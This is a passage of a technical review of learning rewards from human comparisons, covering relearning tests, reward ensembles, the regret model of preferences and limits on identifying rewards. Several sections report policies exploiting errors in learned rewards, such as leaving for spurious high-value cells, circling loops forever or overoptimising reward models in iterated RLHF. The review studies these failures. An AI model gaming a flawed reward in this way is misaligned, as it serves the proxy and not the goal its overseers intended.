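The cause is easier to see in their other main experiment, which uses a grid of 20 by 20 cells divided by a wall with a gap two cells wide. The agent earns reward for staying in the lower half, the "inside" room. The labeller made 2,500 comparisons, a tenth of them on random trajectories. Samplers soon settled inside, so the comparisons often gave little information about the other room.

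McKinney and colleagues ran this experiment with 20 random seeds. When the reward came from a single network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The learned rewards contained spurious high values in the outside room. When one of these values was higher than any inside, the best policy under the learned reward was to leave for that spot.

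In this experiment, McKinney and colleagues calculated a near-optimal policy for the relearners directly from the frozen reward instead of training them by trial and error. The failures were therefore caused by errors in the reward, and not by poor exploration or an unlucky training run, as they might have been in HalfCheetah.

They then replaced the single network with an ensemble of five. Each network learned from its own resampled copy of the comparisons, and they put the outputs on a common scale before averaging them. The samplers did about as well as before, but every relearner now did at least as well as its sampler.

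A rough calculation shows how averaging can have such a large effect. Suppose the errors in 200 unvisited cells are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The largest will be about 2.7 on average. Averaging five networks with independent errors divides the standard deviation by √5, which lowers the largest error to about 1.2. If the reward for staying inside is 2, the relearner would nearly always leave when trained on a single network's reward, but nearly always stay when trained on the average of five.

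Averaging removes only the errors on which the networks differ. This grid world is a favourable case because the reward in an uncompared cell depends mostly on each network's random initial weights. With other kinds of input, the networks may agree on a wrong value, making their average wrong too. In the 2017 ablation, the version trained only on early comparisons failed even though it averaged three networks. Brown and colleagues averaged five networks for their robots, but their Ant still covered only a small fraction of the 182.2 units that a policy trained on the true reward travelled.

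### Why T-REX did well on frozen rewards

T-REX contradicts the strict form of the sceptics' view, because most of its new policies did well without any further comparisons.

The data-crowding hypothesis could reconcile this with the failures. The T-REX comparisons ranged from hopeless play, where a new policy starts, to mediocre play. The early comparisons in the 2017 ablation covered only the lower part of this range, and the HalfCheetah data from the largest budget reached the top but included very little poor performance.

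Some of the robot results support this. T-REX succeeded on HalfCheetah, where McKinney and colleagues saw relearners fail. Its new policy travelled 46.9 units when trained from the worst 9 demonstrations, 61.6 from the worst 12 and 143.4 from the worst 24. Brown and colleagues also ranked the demonstrations without a judge, by when in training the agent had produced them, assuming that later ones were better. With the smallest set, the resulting policy travelled 51.4 units, slightly farther than with the true ranking. A record of an agent gradually improving may be most of what the reward network needs for a task like this.

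But range can't be the whole explanation. For Ant, the larger and much better set of demonstrations barely helped the new policy. In Hero, the new policy failed even though the network had a wide range to learn from, with the best demonstration scoring nearly twice the average. T-REX also failed in Montezuma's Revenge. Hero and Montezuma's Revenge are two of the three games in which the frozen rewards of Ibarz and colleagues collapsed. In Pong, where every demonstration lost, T-REX favoured long rallies, as did the agent in the 2017 ablation. The failures in these games seem to depend on the task as well as on how the researchers chose the clips.

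T-REX had other advantages that have nothing to do with the range of its data:

- In the Atari games, Brown and colleagues passed each predicted reward through a sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the interval between 0 and 1. No accidental error could then be worth hundreds of times as much as good play.
- For the robots, the simulator's penalty for large forces made part of the reward correct from the start.
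- Because the Atari scores come from the best of three training runs, they would not show a failure by one or two relearners. The robot figures, like those of McKinney and colleagues, are averages over several runs.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the range of skill in the comparisons. The HalfCheetah runs with different budgets come closest, since they used the same task, algorithm and number of comparisons. But a larger budget also gives the sampler longer to exploit each version of the reward before the next correction, which might itself affect the final reward.

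### Relearning tests in 2025 and 2026

McKinney and colleagues (2023) called for more evaluations that train a new policy on the finished reward. Explicit tests of this kind are still rare in work on control tasks, but *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) includes one. Its method learns a correction from comparisons and adds it to a human-written reward formula. In each round, a policy trains on the corrected reward, and the labeller compares its trajectories with those of a reference policy.

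After the last round, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on the repaired reward with different random seeds. In simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic policy, with three seeds each, the new policies came close to the best achievable return. When the researchers continued training for more steps than they had used while repairing the reward, the pandemic policy improved but the glucose policy deteriorated. They recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair.

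That advice partly supports the sceptics' view. The reward worked for new policies without further comparisons, but in one of the three tasks it held up only under about as much optimisation as the comparisons had already corrected for. The written formula probably also helped, because it gives sensible values even in states nobody compared. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the formula with a random network in a small grid world, their method no longer came close to the best return.

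Other recent papers train policies on frozen rewards for different reasons. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) does so on 12 tasks from D4RL, a benchmark for offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from recorded trajectories without interacting with the environment. Its reward models differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences, but the resulting policies performed about equally well. This test is less demanding than relearning in a live environment, because the policy can't try unrecorded behaviour during training and be rewarded for it.

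*To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) offers a different explanation for relearning failures. Kim and Choi simulated users who each wanted HalfCheetah or Hopper to move in a particular way, such as at a certain speed. The comparisons covered ten policies at nine stages of training each, along with random behaviour, so crowding should not have been a problem. Every reward model predicted at least 90% of held-out comparisons correctly, but policies trained from random weights served many users badly. Among 12 users who wanted HalfCheetah to run at different speeds, average satisfaction was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. Satisfaction for a target speed of 5 stayed at 0.001, even when Kim and Choi increased training from 0.4 million to 3.2 million steps.

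The same reward models gave better results when training started from other policies. In some cases, a user's satisfaction fell when training started from one policy but rose substantially when it started from a policy trained for someone else. Kim and Choi raised the 12 users' average satisfaction to 0.51 by choosing the starting policies carefully. A frozen reward may therefore score the best behaviour highest and still give a policy early in training too little guidance to reach it.

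This could explain some of the HalfCheetah failures that McKinney and colleagues found. It doesn't fit the Atari collapses, where predicted reward went up, or the two-room grid, where no policy had to search for anything. It's unclear how much the learned rewards contributed to the failures in Kim and Choi's experiments, because their main comparison includes no policy trained on the true reward. True satisfaction falls steeply away from the preferred speed, so a new policy might have got stuck even with the true reward.

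With language models, restarting the policy can even help. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the cycle of comparisons, reward fitting and policy training four times, with a larger reward model standing in for human labellers. In one version, each round's policy continued from the last. In another, each round restarted from the base model, which had been trained on example answers but not yet on any reward. Restarting was the most robust choice, whereas policies that continued between rounds had trouble recovering once they had exploited a flawed reward. If a learned reward worked only for the policy trained alongside it, restarting should have done harm.

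But the base model is a much easier case than a robot with random weights, because it can already write answers, and its own answers were among those compared in the first round. Fitting the reward to the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones, mainly because there were more of them. When Wolf and colleagues kept the number of comparisons fixed and drew from all the rounds, the advantage was slight. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds brought no significant gain over the latest one when the models had 70 million parameters, but it helped considerably more at 160 million. New comparisons made the reward harder to exploit from round to round, with most of the improvement in the first three rounds. After the fourth, a small amount of exploitation remained in every version.

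## The view that comparisons teach an advantage function and not a reward

Both views so far assume that the fitted function estimates a reward. W. Bradley Knox, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and their colleagues dispute this. They argue that people who compare two clips tend to judge how good the agent's decisions were. If so, the usual training procedure fits an *advantage function*, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available, counting everything that happens later. An advantage function works well as a reward in the environment it came from, but it depends on that environment's dynamics, which weakens the main reason for keeping a learned reward.

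### Partial return and regret

Suppose a van has to reach a goal and gets a reward of −1 for every move. In one clip it makes two moves towards the goal, and in another it makes two moves away from it. The rewards add up to −2 in both clips, but most people would probably prefer the first.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use an example like this to criticise the standard formula. They call the sum of the rewards within a clip its *partial return*. The standard formula, written more compactly than before, is then the partial-return model:

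$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \text{logistic}\left(\sum_t r(s^1_t,a^1_t) - \sum_t r(s^2_t,a^2_t)\right), \qquad \text{logistic}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Their alternative starts from the advantage function:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

Q\* is the best achievable return defined earlier, and V\*(s) is its value for the best action in state s. The advantage is therefore zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. A clip's *regret* is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed, and the regret model says that people tend to prefer the clip with less of it:

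$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \text{logistic}\left(\sum_t A^*(s^1_t,a^1_t) - \sum_t A^*(s^2_t,a^2_t)\right)$$

Driving towards the goal has a regret of 0. Driving away has a regret of 4, because the van has wasted two moves and needs two more to get back. The regret model therefore predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time, while the partial-return model predicts 50%.

If the dynamics are deterministic, a clip's regret equals V\* at its start, minus the rewards within it, minus V\* at its end, so the regret model accounts for where a clip begins and ends. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, one car speeds towards a brick wall but the clip stops before the crash, while another car avoids a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, since only the second contains any damage, but the second has the lower regret.

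The partial return and regret models also differ when outcomes depend on chance. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but also positive regret if buying tickets is a bad bet.

### How people judged a delivery game

To test which model fits real people better, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and taught them a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. Moves cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, and some cells held a coin or a roadblock. Bad driving was easy to spot, but the best route was hard to work out from most cells.

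After practising, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the game, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. They then gave each model the true reward, fitted only its scale, and measured how well the model predicted people's answers.

The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the answer a person actually gave. Regret described people's answers better than partial return did, but neither model predicted individual answers with much confidence.

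A second test gives stronger evidence of what people attend to. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more from start to end. The rank correlation was at least 0.3 in both groups of pairs that were large and varied enough to test.

These people knew the rules and the exact value of everything on the grid, but a labeller watching an unfamiliar robot may have little idea what the best action would have achieved. *SP3O* (2026), which proposes another way to learn from compared segments, makes this objection. Its model assumes only that labellers understand what tends to happen under the policy they are judging. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), people add up the rewards in a clip and the value they anticipate from its last state. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning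 in Large Language Models* (2026) argues similarly that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by imagining how it will continue.

These models are based on different assumptions about what people imagine after the clip ends and how accurately they imagine it, but in all of them the labels contain some information about the dynamics as well as the goal. The worry about transfer therefore doesn't depend on the regret model being exactly right.

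### Why ordinary training finds the advantage

In a second paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues examine what happens when engineers assume people judge by partial return but people actually judge by regret.

1. Both models have the same form. Each adds up some function g over the steps of a clip and applies the logistic function to the difference between the two totals.
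2. Training adjusts g until the predicted choices match the labels as closely as possible. The loss contains only g and the labels, so nothing in it requires g to be a reward.
3. If people judge by partial return, the true reward r reproduces their choices, and training moves g towards r.
4. If people judge by regret, A\* reproduces their choices, and training moves g towards A\*. In the van example, people choose the first clip 98% of the time, so g has to give the two clips totals that differ by 4. The true reward can't do this, because its totals are equal.

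The network, the loss and the code are the same whether the comparisons teach a reward or an advantage function. Either way, the engineer calls the result a reward and passes it to a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

Most of the relearning experiments described earlier could not have revealed this problem. In the tests by McKinney and colleagues, for example, a program chose between clips by adding up the true reward in each, so the fitted function was an estimate of a reward. The regret view is mainly a claim about human labels.

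### Why the mistake does little harm in training

Suppose the fitted function equals A\* exactly and an agent treats it as a reward. In every state, the best actions score zero and all others score less. The agent's highest possible return is therefore zero, which it gets only by choosing a best action at every step. Knox and colleagues prove that the set of optimal policies is the same as under the true reward. The discount factor makes no difference, because the best possible future is always worth zero.

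The advantage function can even be easier to learn from than the true reward. An agent trained on the true reward may not discover that it took a wrong turn until it arrives late, whereas one trained on the advantage function loses points at the turn itself. In 100 small grid worlds, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, needed less practice with a learned advantage function than with the true reward. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be why the standard method works so well even though it describes people's choices poorly.

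However, a fitted function always contains some error, and a constant added to every score can change what the agent does in tasks that can end early. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal such a constant, so they may not show whether the best actions score 0, slightly more or slightly less. If an agent can go round a loop and collect a positive total each time, it does best by circling forever. If every loop has a negative total, it does best by ending the episode, even if the real task was to keep going.

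Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 90 small grid worlds. They varied the number of comparisons, the length of the clips and whether the simulated labeller made random errors, which gave 1,080 runs. In each run they used the same learned function in two ways. One agent treated it as a reward and maximised the total, while the other took the highest-scoring action in each state. The problem doesn't affect the second agent, because adding a constant doesn't change which action scores highest.

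The two agents performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which agent would do better. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

Including clips that continue past the end of an episode, and fixing the reward there at zero, partly solves the problem by giving the other scores a reference point. In 30 larger grid worlds, this moved the best action's score closer to zero. Christiano and colleagues may have avoided much of the problem by removing early endings from their tasks. Knox and colleagues warn that the standard method often introduces an arbitrary bias towards or away from ending an episode.

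### A blocked corridor

None of these experiments changed the dynamics after the function had been learned. Knox and colleagues did not test the following inference from their result.

An agent stands at a junction and receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the goal. The left corridor leads to the goal in two steps and the right one in four. The best return from the junction is −2, so going left has an advantage of 0 and going right has an advantage of −2. Continuing forwards along either corridor has an advantage of 0. An agent that uses these advantages as its reward correctly goes left.

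A barrier now blocks the left corridor just after its first cell. An agent that pushes against it stays where it is. The table compares the agent's options under the true reward and under the old advantages.

| Behaviour from the junction | Total true reward | Total of old advantages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Go left and push at the barrier forever | falls without limit | 0 |
| Go right and walk to the goal | −4 | −2 |

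Under the true reward, every push at the barrier lowers the total, so a planner that knows about the barrier chooses the right-hand corridor. Under the old advantages, pushing forwards still scores zero because it used to be the best action in that cell. The agent therefore goes left and pushes at the barrier forever. More training won't change this, because the behaviour is optimal under those advantages.

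The error comes from an outdated prediction. Without randomness or discounting, the advantage function can be written as

$$A^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

where s′ is the state the action leads to. For the first step left, this gives −1 + (−1) − (−2) = 0. The value of −1 for the first cell of the left corridor assumes that the goal is one step ahead. Once the barrier is up, the goal is five steps away, because the agent has to go back to the junction and take the right corridor. With values worked out again for the new dynamics, going left has an advantage of −2 and going right has an advantage of 0.

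Fu and colleagues observed a similar failure in their altered maze, although they learned the reward from demonstrations. Rewards that depended on both state and action encouraged the agent to take its old path, which was now blocked. Of the methods they tried, only their own, with a reward that depended on the state alone, consistently led the agent to the goal. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* explains that this can happen because a function of state and action can include a hidden prediction of the next state, which becomes wrong when the dynamics change. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves more generally that anything calculated from Q\* is too ambiguous to guarantee transfer to different dynamics.

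One result from the delivery game is evidence against this view. Knox and colleagues used the rewards they had learned from people's comparisons to plan routes on 100 new maps. If the partial-return model had learned advantages from the original map, its rewards should have done worse than those fitted with the regret model. They did somewhat worse with some amounts of data, but the difference was not statistically significant.

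This is probably because the learned rewards were only weighted sums of six features, which left little room to record the best direction in each cell of the original map. A neural network that receives the agent's position and action could store that information. The blocked-corridor failure is therefore plausible for the networks engineers normally use, but this experiment can't show how often it would happen.

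The program can also keep the regret model and still learn a reward, by searching for one whose advantages explain the labels rather than treating the fitted function as the reward. In the corridor, a reward of −1 per step would explain them, and a planner could use it again after the barrier goes up. Unlimited comparisons would then identify a reward with the right optimal policies in the original environment, though some ambiguity about the reward would remain.

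The method takes a lot of computation because the program has to recalculate the best achievable returns each time training changes the reward. Knox and colleagues approximated these returns using a fixed set of policies prepared in advance, and demonstrated the method only with simple rewards in grid worlds.

### Learning a policy without a reward

If comparisons reveal which actions are best, an engineer could skip learning a reward. The simplest way is to fit the advantage function and take the highest-scoring action in each state. Finding that action is easy with four possible moves but hard for a robot whose motors can apply any force within a range.

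Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid that search by training the policy directly on the comparisons. They use a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied. In this version the advantage of an action equals α log π\*(a|s), where π\*(a|s) is the probability that the optimal policy takes the action and α sets the weight on variety. Substituting this into the regret model removes the advantage function:

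$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \text{logistic}\left(\sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a^1_t \mid s^1_t) - \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a^2_t \mid s^2_t)\right)$$

Training makes the actions in preferred clips more probable relative to those in rejected ones. For example, suppose two clips are each two steps long, and α and γ are both 1. If the policy gives each action in the first clip a probability of 0.5 and each action in the second a probability of 0.25, the formula predicts that people will prefer the first clip 80% of the time. If they prefer it more often than that, training makes the first clip's actions more probable relative to the second's.

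Hejna and colleagues tested contrastive preference learning on six simulated robot-arm tasks. They collected behaviour from policies that succeeded about half the time, and a program labelled the clips by estimated regret. They mainly compared the method with one that fitted a reward and then trained a policy on recorded behaviour. When the program compared every pair of clips and the policies received the robot's state directly, contrastive preference learning did better on all six tasks. For example, it succeeded at opening a drawer 83.6% of the time, against 71.1% for the reward-based method. With camera images and only one comparison for every two clips, the methods were about equal on most tasks. Contrastive preference learning also trained 1.6 times as fast on images and needed less than a quarter as many parameters.

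The labels came from a program that used the regret model, so these results show that the method works when labels follow that model, but not that people label robot clips this way.

With limited data, many policies fit the comparisons equally well, and some give high probabilities to actions that don't appear in the data. Hejna and colleagues discouraged this by starting from a policy trained by imitation and giving rejected clips less weight. Later work, including *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), has adopted the approach.

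A related method also does without a reward network, but it doesn't accept the regret model. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, train a network to estimate Q, the expected return after each action. They then rearrange the equation that defines Q to find the reward it implies:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

Training adjusts Q until these implied rewards fit the comparisons under the ordinary partial-return model. On six of eight robot datasets with human comparisons, the method matched or beat the researchers' own version with a separate reward network. Its results also varied less between runs. But Q and the policy both change during training, so the implied reward changes too, which sometimes made learning unstable.

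Neither method produces a separate reward that an engineer could take to a new environment. If someone blocks the left corridor, a policy from contrastive preference learning still goes left, just as an imitated policy would. Hejna and colleagues prove that the learned policy is always optimal for some reward, but that reward can be the advantage function itself, which also depends on the old dynamics. With inverse preference learning, an engineer could in principle calculate the implied reward under the old dynamics and use it to plan again. That reward might still be wrong in the new environment, and the published tests did not examine this.

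### Changing how people compare

Supporters of the standard method can reply that training or a different question might lead people to judge clips by return, which would bring the fitted function closer to a reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used the delivery game to test whether people's judgements can be changed. They tried to move some groups towards partial return and others towards regret, and compared each group with people who had received no such guidance.

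| Intervention | Target | People (guided / unguided) | Did the labels move towards the target? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Show each clip's partial return or regret | Return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | Return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, collect labels in another | Return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
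| | Regret | 10 / 10 | No clear change | Yes |
| Reword the question | Return | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, but not significantly | Yes |

The first intervention is only a proof of concept, because an engineer who could display each clip's true return would not need to learn a reward. Rewording the question is much more practical. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people slightly towards choosing by return. In Christiano and colleagues' running task, the instructions to prefer the clip in which the robot moved further right may have had a similar effect.

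The reply is therefore partly right, but people did not easily adopt return as their basis for judging. In the test with a second game, the labels of people trained to use partial return still fitted that model less well than the unguided group's labels fitted regret. In the original game, teaching people to calculate return moved their labels towards the target but led to worse learned rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse rewards to the fact that the partial-return model does not fully determine the reward. The arbitrary constant is one example of this.

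Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the van to a random place, the researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider both the rewards in a clip and where the van ended up. Instead, the group's preferences shifted significantly towards regret. Most of these groups had only nine or ten people, so the size of any effect is uncertain.

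Another option is to have people compare trajectories that start in the same state and run until the task ends, so that the labeller has no future to imagine. If the dynamics are also deterministic, regret and partial return predict the same choices. For this reason, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had their simulated labeller compare whole trajectories in their work on repairing reward functions. The drawback is that each label then covers many more steps, so it gives less indication of which steps were good or bad.

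## What unlimited comparisons can and cannot settle about the reward

Even if labellers judge clips by adding up the rewards in them, so that the fitted function estimates a reward and not an advantage function, the estimate may still be wrong. Different reward functions can predict the same answer to every possible comparison, so collecting more answers won't reveal which one is true. Some differences between these functions never affect behaviour, but others change the best policy when the dynamics change.

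Joar Skalse and colleagues, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which differences between reward functions cannot be resolved by demonstrations, comparisons and several other kinds of data. They assume unlimited data, so their results describe the best that any learning method could do.

### Rewards that fit the data equally well

Skalse and colleagues treat each kind of data as a function f that takes a reward and returns everything an observer could ever learn from that source. For comparisons, f(R) gives the probability, for every pair of clips, that a labeller with reward R prefers the first. The data *determine the reward up to* a set of changes T if

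$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \iff R_2 = t(R_1) \text{ for some } t \in T$$

T is the set of all changes to the reward that leave the data the same. If T contains only the identity, which leaves the reward unchanged, the data determine the reward uniquely. Otherwise the reward is only *partially identifiable*. For example, when all clips have the same length, T includes adding the same constant to the reward of every step.

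An engineer can ignore this ambiguity if all the remaining rewards lead to the same result in the planned use. If that use is training a policy for the original environment, the rewards only need to share a best policy there. If the reward will be reused under new dynamics, they also need to share a best policy under those dynamics. When they don't, choosing the wrong reward may make the resulting policy perform much worse or only slightly worse, and *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems* proposes a way to quantify the loss.

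In this analysis, the reward R(s, a, s′) can depend on the next state s′ as well as on the state s and the action a. The same action in the same state can therefore earn less reward if it leads to a fall.

### Potential shaping

One change that often escapes notice is *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999:

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potential Φ can take any value in each state, except that it must be zero once the task has ended. Suppose a doorway has a potential of 10, all other states have a potential of 0, and there is no discounting. The agent gains 10 on entering the doorway and loses 10 on leaving it. Over a whole trajectory these gains and losses cancel, and the return changes only by the potential of the starting state. The returns of all trajectories from the same starting state therefore shift by the same amount,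 so the best policy stays the same.

Skalse and Abate prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, whatever the dynamics, two rewards agree on every choice between distributions of trajectories from the same start exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number. If the data determine the reward up to these two changes, the learned reward will also give the right policy under new dynamics.

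But data unaffected by potential shaping can't guarantee transfer to a different discount factor, even a very close one. Skalse and Abate explain why with the following construction. Suppose an agent can reach its goal directly or through a middle state, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding 90 to the reward for entering the middle state and subtracting 100 from the reward for leaving it doesn't change the detour's value, because 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same changes make the detour worth 9 less, so the agent will avoid it if it used to be better than the direct route by less than 9.

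### Redistribution over successor states

The second change matters more for new dynamics. When an action can have several outcomes, *successor-state redistribution* moves reward from one outcome to another while keeping the action's average reward the same:

$$\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, R_1(s,a,s') = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, R_2(s,a,s')$$

For example, suppose a robot can stand still for a reward of 0 or take a step, and the episode ends after either action. The step succeeds with probability 0.9 and slips with probability 0.1. The table shows two possible rewards for the step.

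| Reward for success | Reward for a slip | Average when 10% of steps slip | Average when 50% slip |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | −5 | 0.4 | −2 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.4 | 2 |

On the original floor, both rewards favour taking the step. If the floor gets wet and half of all steps slip, the first reward favours standing still, but the second still favours stepping and rewards the robot for slipping.

Demonstrations on the dry floor don't show which of the two rewards is correct. A perfect expert takes the step under either reward. A fallible expert who follows the usual logistic rule takes it about 60% of the time under either, because the rule depends only on the average of 0.4.

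Comparing a success with a slip quickly distinguishes the two rewards. A labeller with the first reward prefers the success 99.8% of the time, because that reward scores it 6 higher than the slip. A labeller with the second reward prefers the slip 98% of the time.

### What each kind of comparison reveals

A *transition* is a state, an action and the state that follows. It is *impossible* if the dynamics never produce that next state from that state and action, and *unreachable* if no trajectory from a permitted starting state includes it. In the table, "noisy" labellers make mistakes with exactly the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula, and "noiseless" labellers always choose the clip with the higher return.

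| Data, in unlimited supply | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of segments | Rewards on impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every start; rewards on unreachable transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of segments | At least the scale of the reward and impossible transitions; in some environments, much more |
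| Demonstrations by a fallible expert | Potential shaping; redistribution; rewards on unreachable transitions |

The proof for noisy comparisons of segments uses a comparison between a single step and a segment of no steps, which has a return of 0. If the labeller prefers the single step with probability P, its reward is log(P/(1 − P)), so a probability of 73% means a reward of about 1. Repeating this comparison for every possible transition gives the whole reward function.

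Comparing two one-step clips reveals the difference between their rewards in the same way, without requiring anyone to watch a clip with no steps. Only a constant added to every reward then remains unknown. Adding a constant is potential shaping in a task that never ends, so it doesn't change which policies are best, but it can produce the endless loops that Knox and colleagues found if the task can end early.

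Comparisons of whole trajectories reveal less about the reward because the labeller judges only the total. The doorway's bonus and penalty cancel in every trajectory that passes through it, so these comparisons cannot reveal them. A clip that stops in the doorway would reveal the bonus because it ends before the penalty applies.

A labeller who sometimes makes mistakes can be more informative than one who never does. Perfect answers show only which clip has the higher return. In the Bradley–Terry model, mistakes become rarer as the difference in return grows, so their frequency also shows how large that difference is.

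When outcomes are random, knowing only how they rank may not be enough to find the best policy. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1 or gamble on an even chance of winning 3 or getting nothing. The gamble is better because it is worth 1.5 on average. If the prize were 1.5, the gamble would be worth only 0.75 and the sure reward would be better, but a noiseless labeller would still rank the three outcomes in the same order. Knox and colleagues use a similar class of environments to prove that noiseless comparisons of return can fail to identify the best policy.

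Longer segments sometimes supply the missing information. If the agent can collect a sure reward of 1 twice in a row, a labeller can compare that total with a single prize, which distinguishes a prize of 3 from a prize of 1.5. Skalse and colleagues give one environment where such comparisons determine everything about the reward except its scale, and another where almost any positive number could replace the only nonzero reward without changing any comparison. They also prove that choices between lotteries, such as "1 for certain or an even chance of 3", determine the reward up to scale, potential shaping and unreachable transitions, even when the labeller never errs.

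Christiano and colleagues used a simulated labeller that made no errors, so in principle its answers contained less information than the error-prone answers McKinney and colleagues used. The clips were many steps long and combined rewards in varied ways, which probably made up for some of the missing information.

### The transfer theorem

The slip example is an instance of a general result proved by Skalse and colleagues. For any true reward, any old and new dynamics, and any choice of a number L(s, a) for each state and action where the dynamics differ, some redistribution of the true reward under the old dynamics has those numbers as its average rewards under the new dynamics. Data that are unaffected by such redistribution cannot distinguish the redistributed reward from the true one, so they put no limit on how wrong the learned reward can be for actions whose dynamics changed.

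The proof solves two equations for each of these actions. Let x be the reward for a successful step and y the reward for a slip:

$$0.9x + 0.1y = 0.4, \qquad 0.5x + 0.5y = L$$

The solution is x = 0.5 − 0.25L and y = 2.25L − 0.5. Setting L to −2 or 2 gives the two rewards in the example. Setting it to 100 gives −24.5 for a success and 224.5 for a slip, which still average 0.4 on the dry floor. A solution exists whenever the old and new probabilities differ, because both sets add up to 1, so neither can be a multiple of the other.

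The theorem applies to any data that can be calculated from Q\*, the best achievable return after each action. This includes the choices of a perfect expert and of the two fallible experts that most methods for learning from demonstrations assume. The theorem does not cover comparisons judged by return, because these depend on what happened in each clip, and Q\* contains only averages over possible outcomes.

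This gives comparisons an advantage over demonstrations, but only if people judge by return. A labeller who judges by regret has no reason to prefer the lucky clip of the step to the unlucky one, because both show the same decision. The advantage function that explains such answers can be calculated from Q\*, so the theorem applies to it. The regret model would handle the gamble correctly. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that it also has better identifiability properties in other respects. Judging a decision by its average outcome helps the learner find the best policy in the original environment, but it hides the rewards of individual outcomes, which the learner would need if the probabilities of those outcomes changed.

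The theorem also describes a worst case. If slips rise only from 10% to 11%, an average of −2 requires rewards of 24.4 for success and −215.6 for a slip. A learning method that favours moderate numbers is unlikely to produce these. Skalse and Abate suggest that guarantees may improve when the true reward is probably simple and the method favours simple rewards. Demonstrations can therefore still produce a reward that transfers, but the data do not guarantee it.

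### Outcomes that could not happen in training

Even perfect comparisons cannot determine the reward for outcomes that never occur in training. Suppose a closed gate keeps the robot away from a staircase during training, and comparisons establish that a successful step is worth 1 and a slip −5. Someone later leaves the gate open, and a step now succeeds with probability 0.6, slips with probability 0.1 and sends the robot down the stairs with probability 0.3.

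The two familiar outcomes contribute 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 to the average. If the learned reward for falling down the stairs is −20, the average is −5.9 and the robot stands still. If that reward is 10, the average is 3.1 and the robot steps towards the stairs. Both rewards fit every comparison, because the fall was impossible in training.

Segment comparisons are therefore enough when the new dynamics only change the probabilities of outcomes that were already possible. But if each action has a single certain outcome, any change to the dynamics gives at least one action an outcome that was impossible before. If the reward can depend on the state, the action and the next state, comparisons then guarantee nothing about the reward for actions whose outcomes changed. In the blocked corridor, for example, no clip from before the barrier went up could show a push that leaves the agent where it was.

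To close this gap, an engineer has to assume that the reward depends on fewer variables. If it depends only on the current state, an agent waiting at a barrier gets the same reward it always got for being in that cell. This kind of reward worked in the altered maze of Fu and colleagues. If the reward depends on the state and the action but not on the outcome, there is nothing to redistribute, and the transfer theorem no longer applies. Comparing segments would then determine the reward for every state and action, apart from the constant, and that reward would carry over to the new dynamics.

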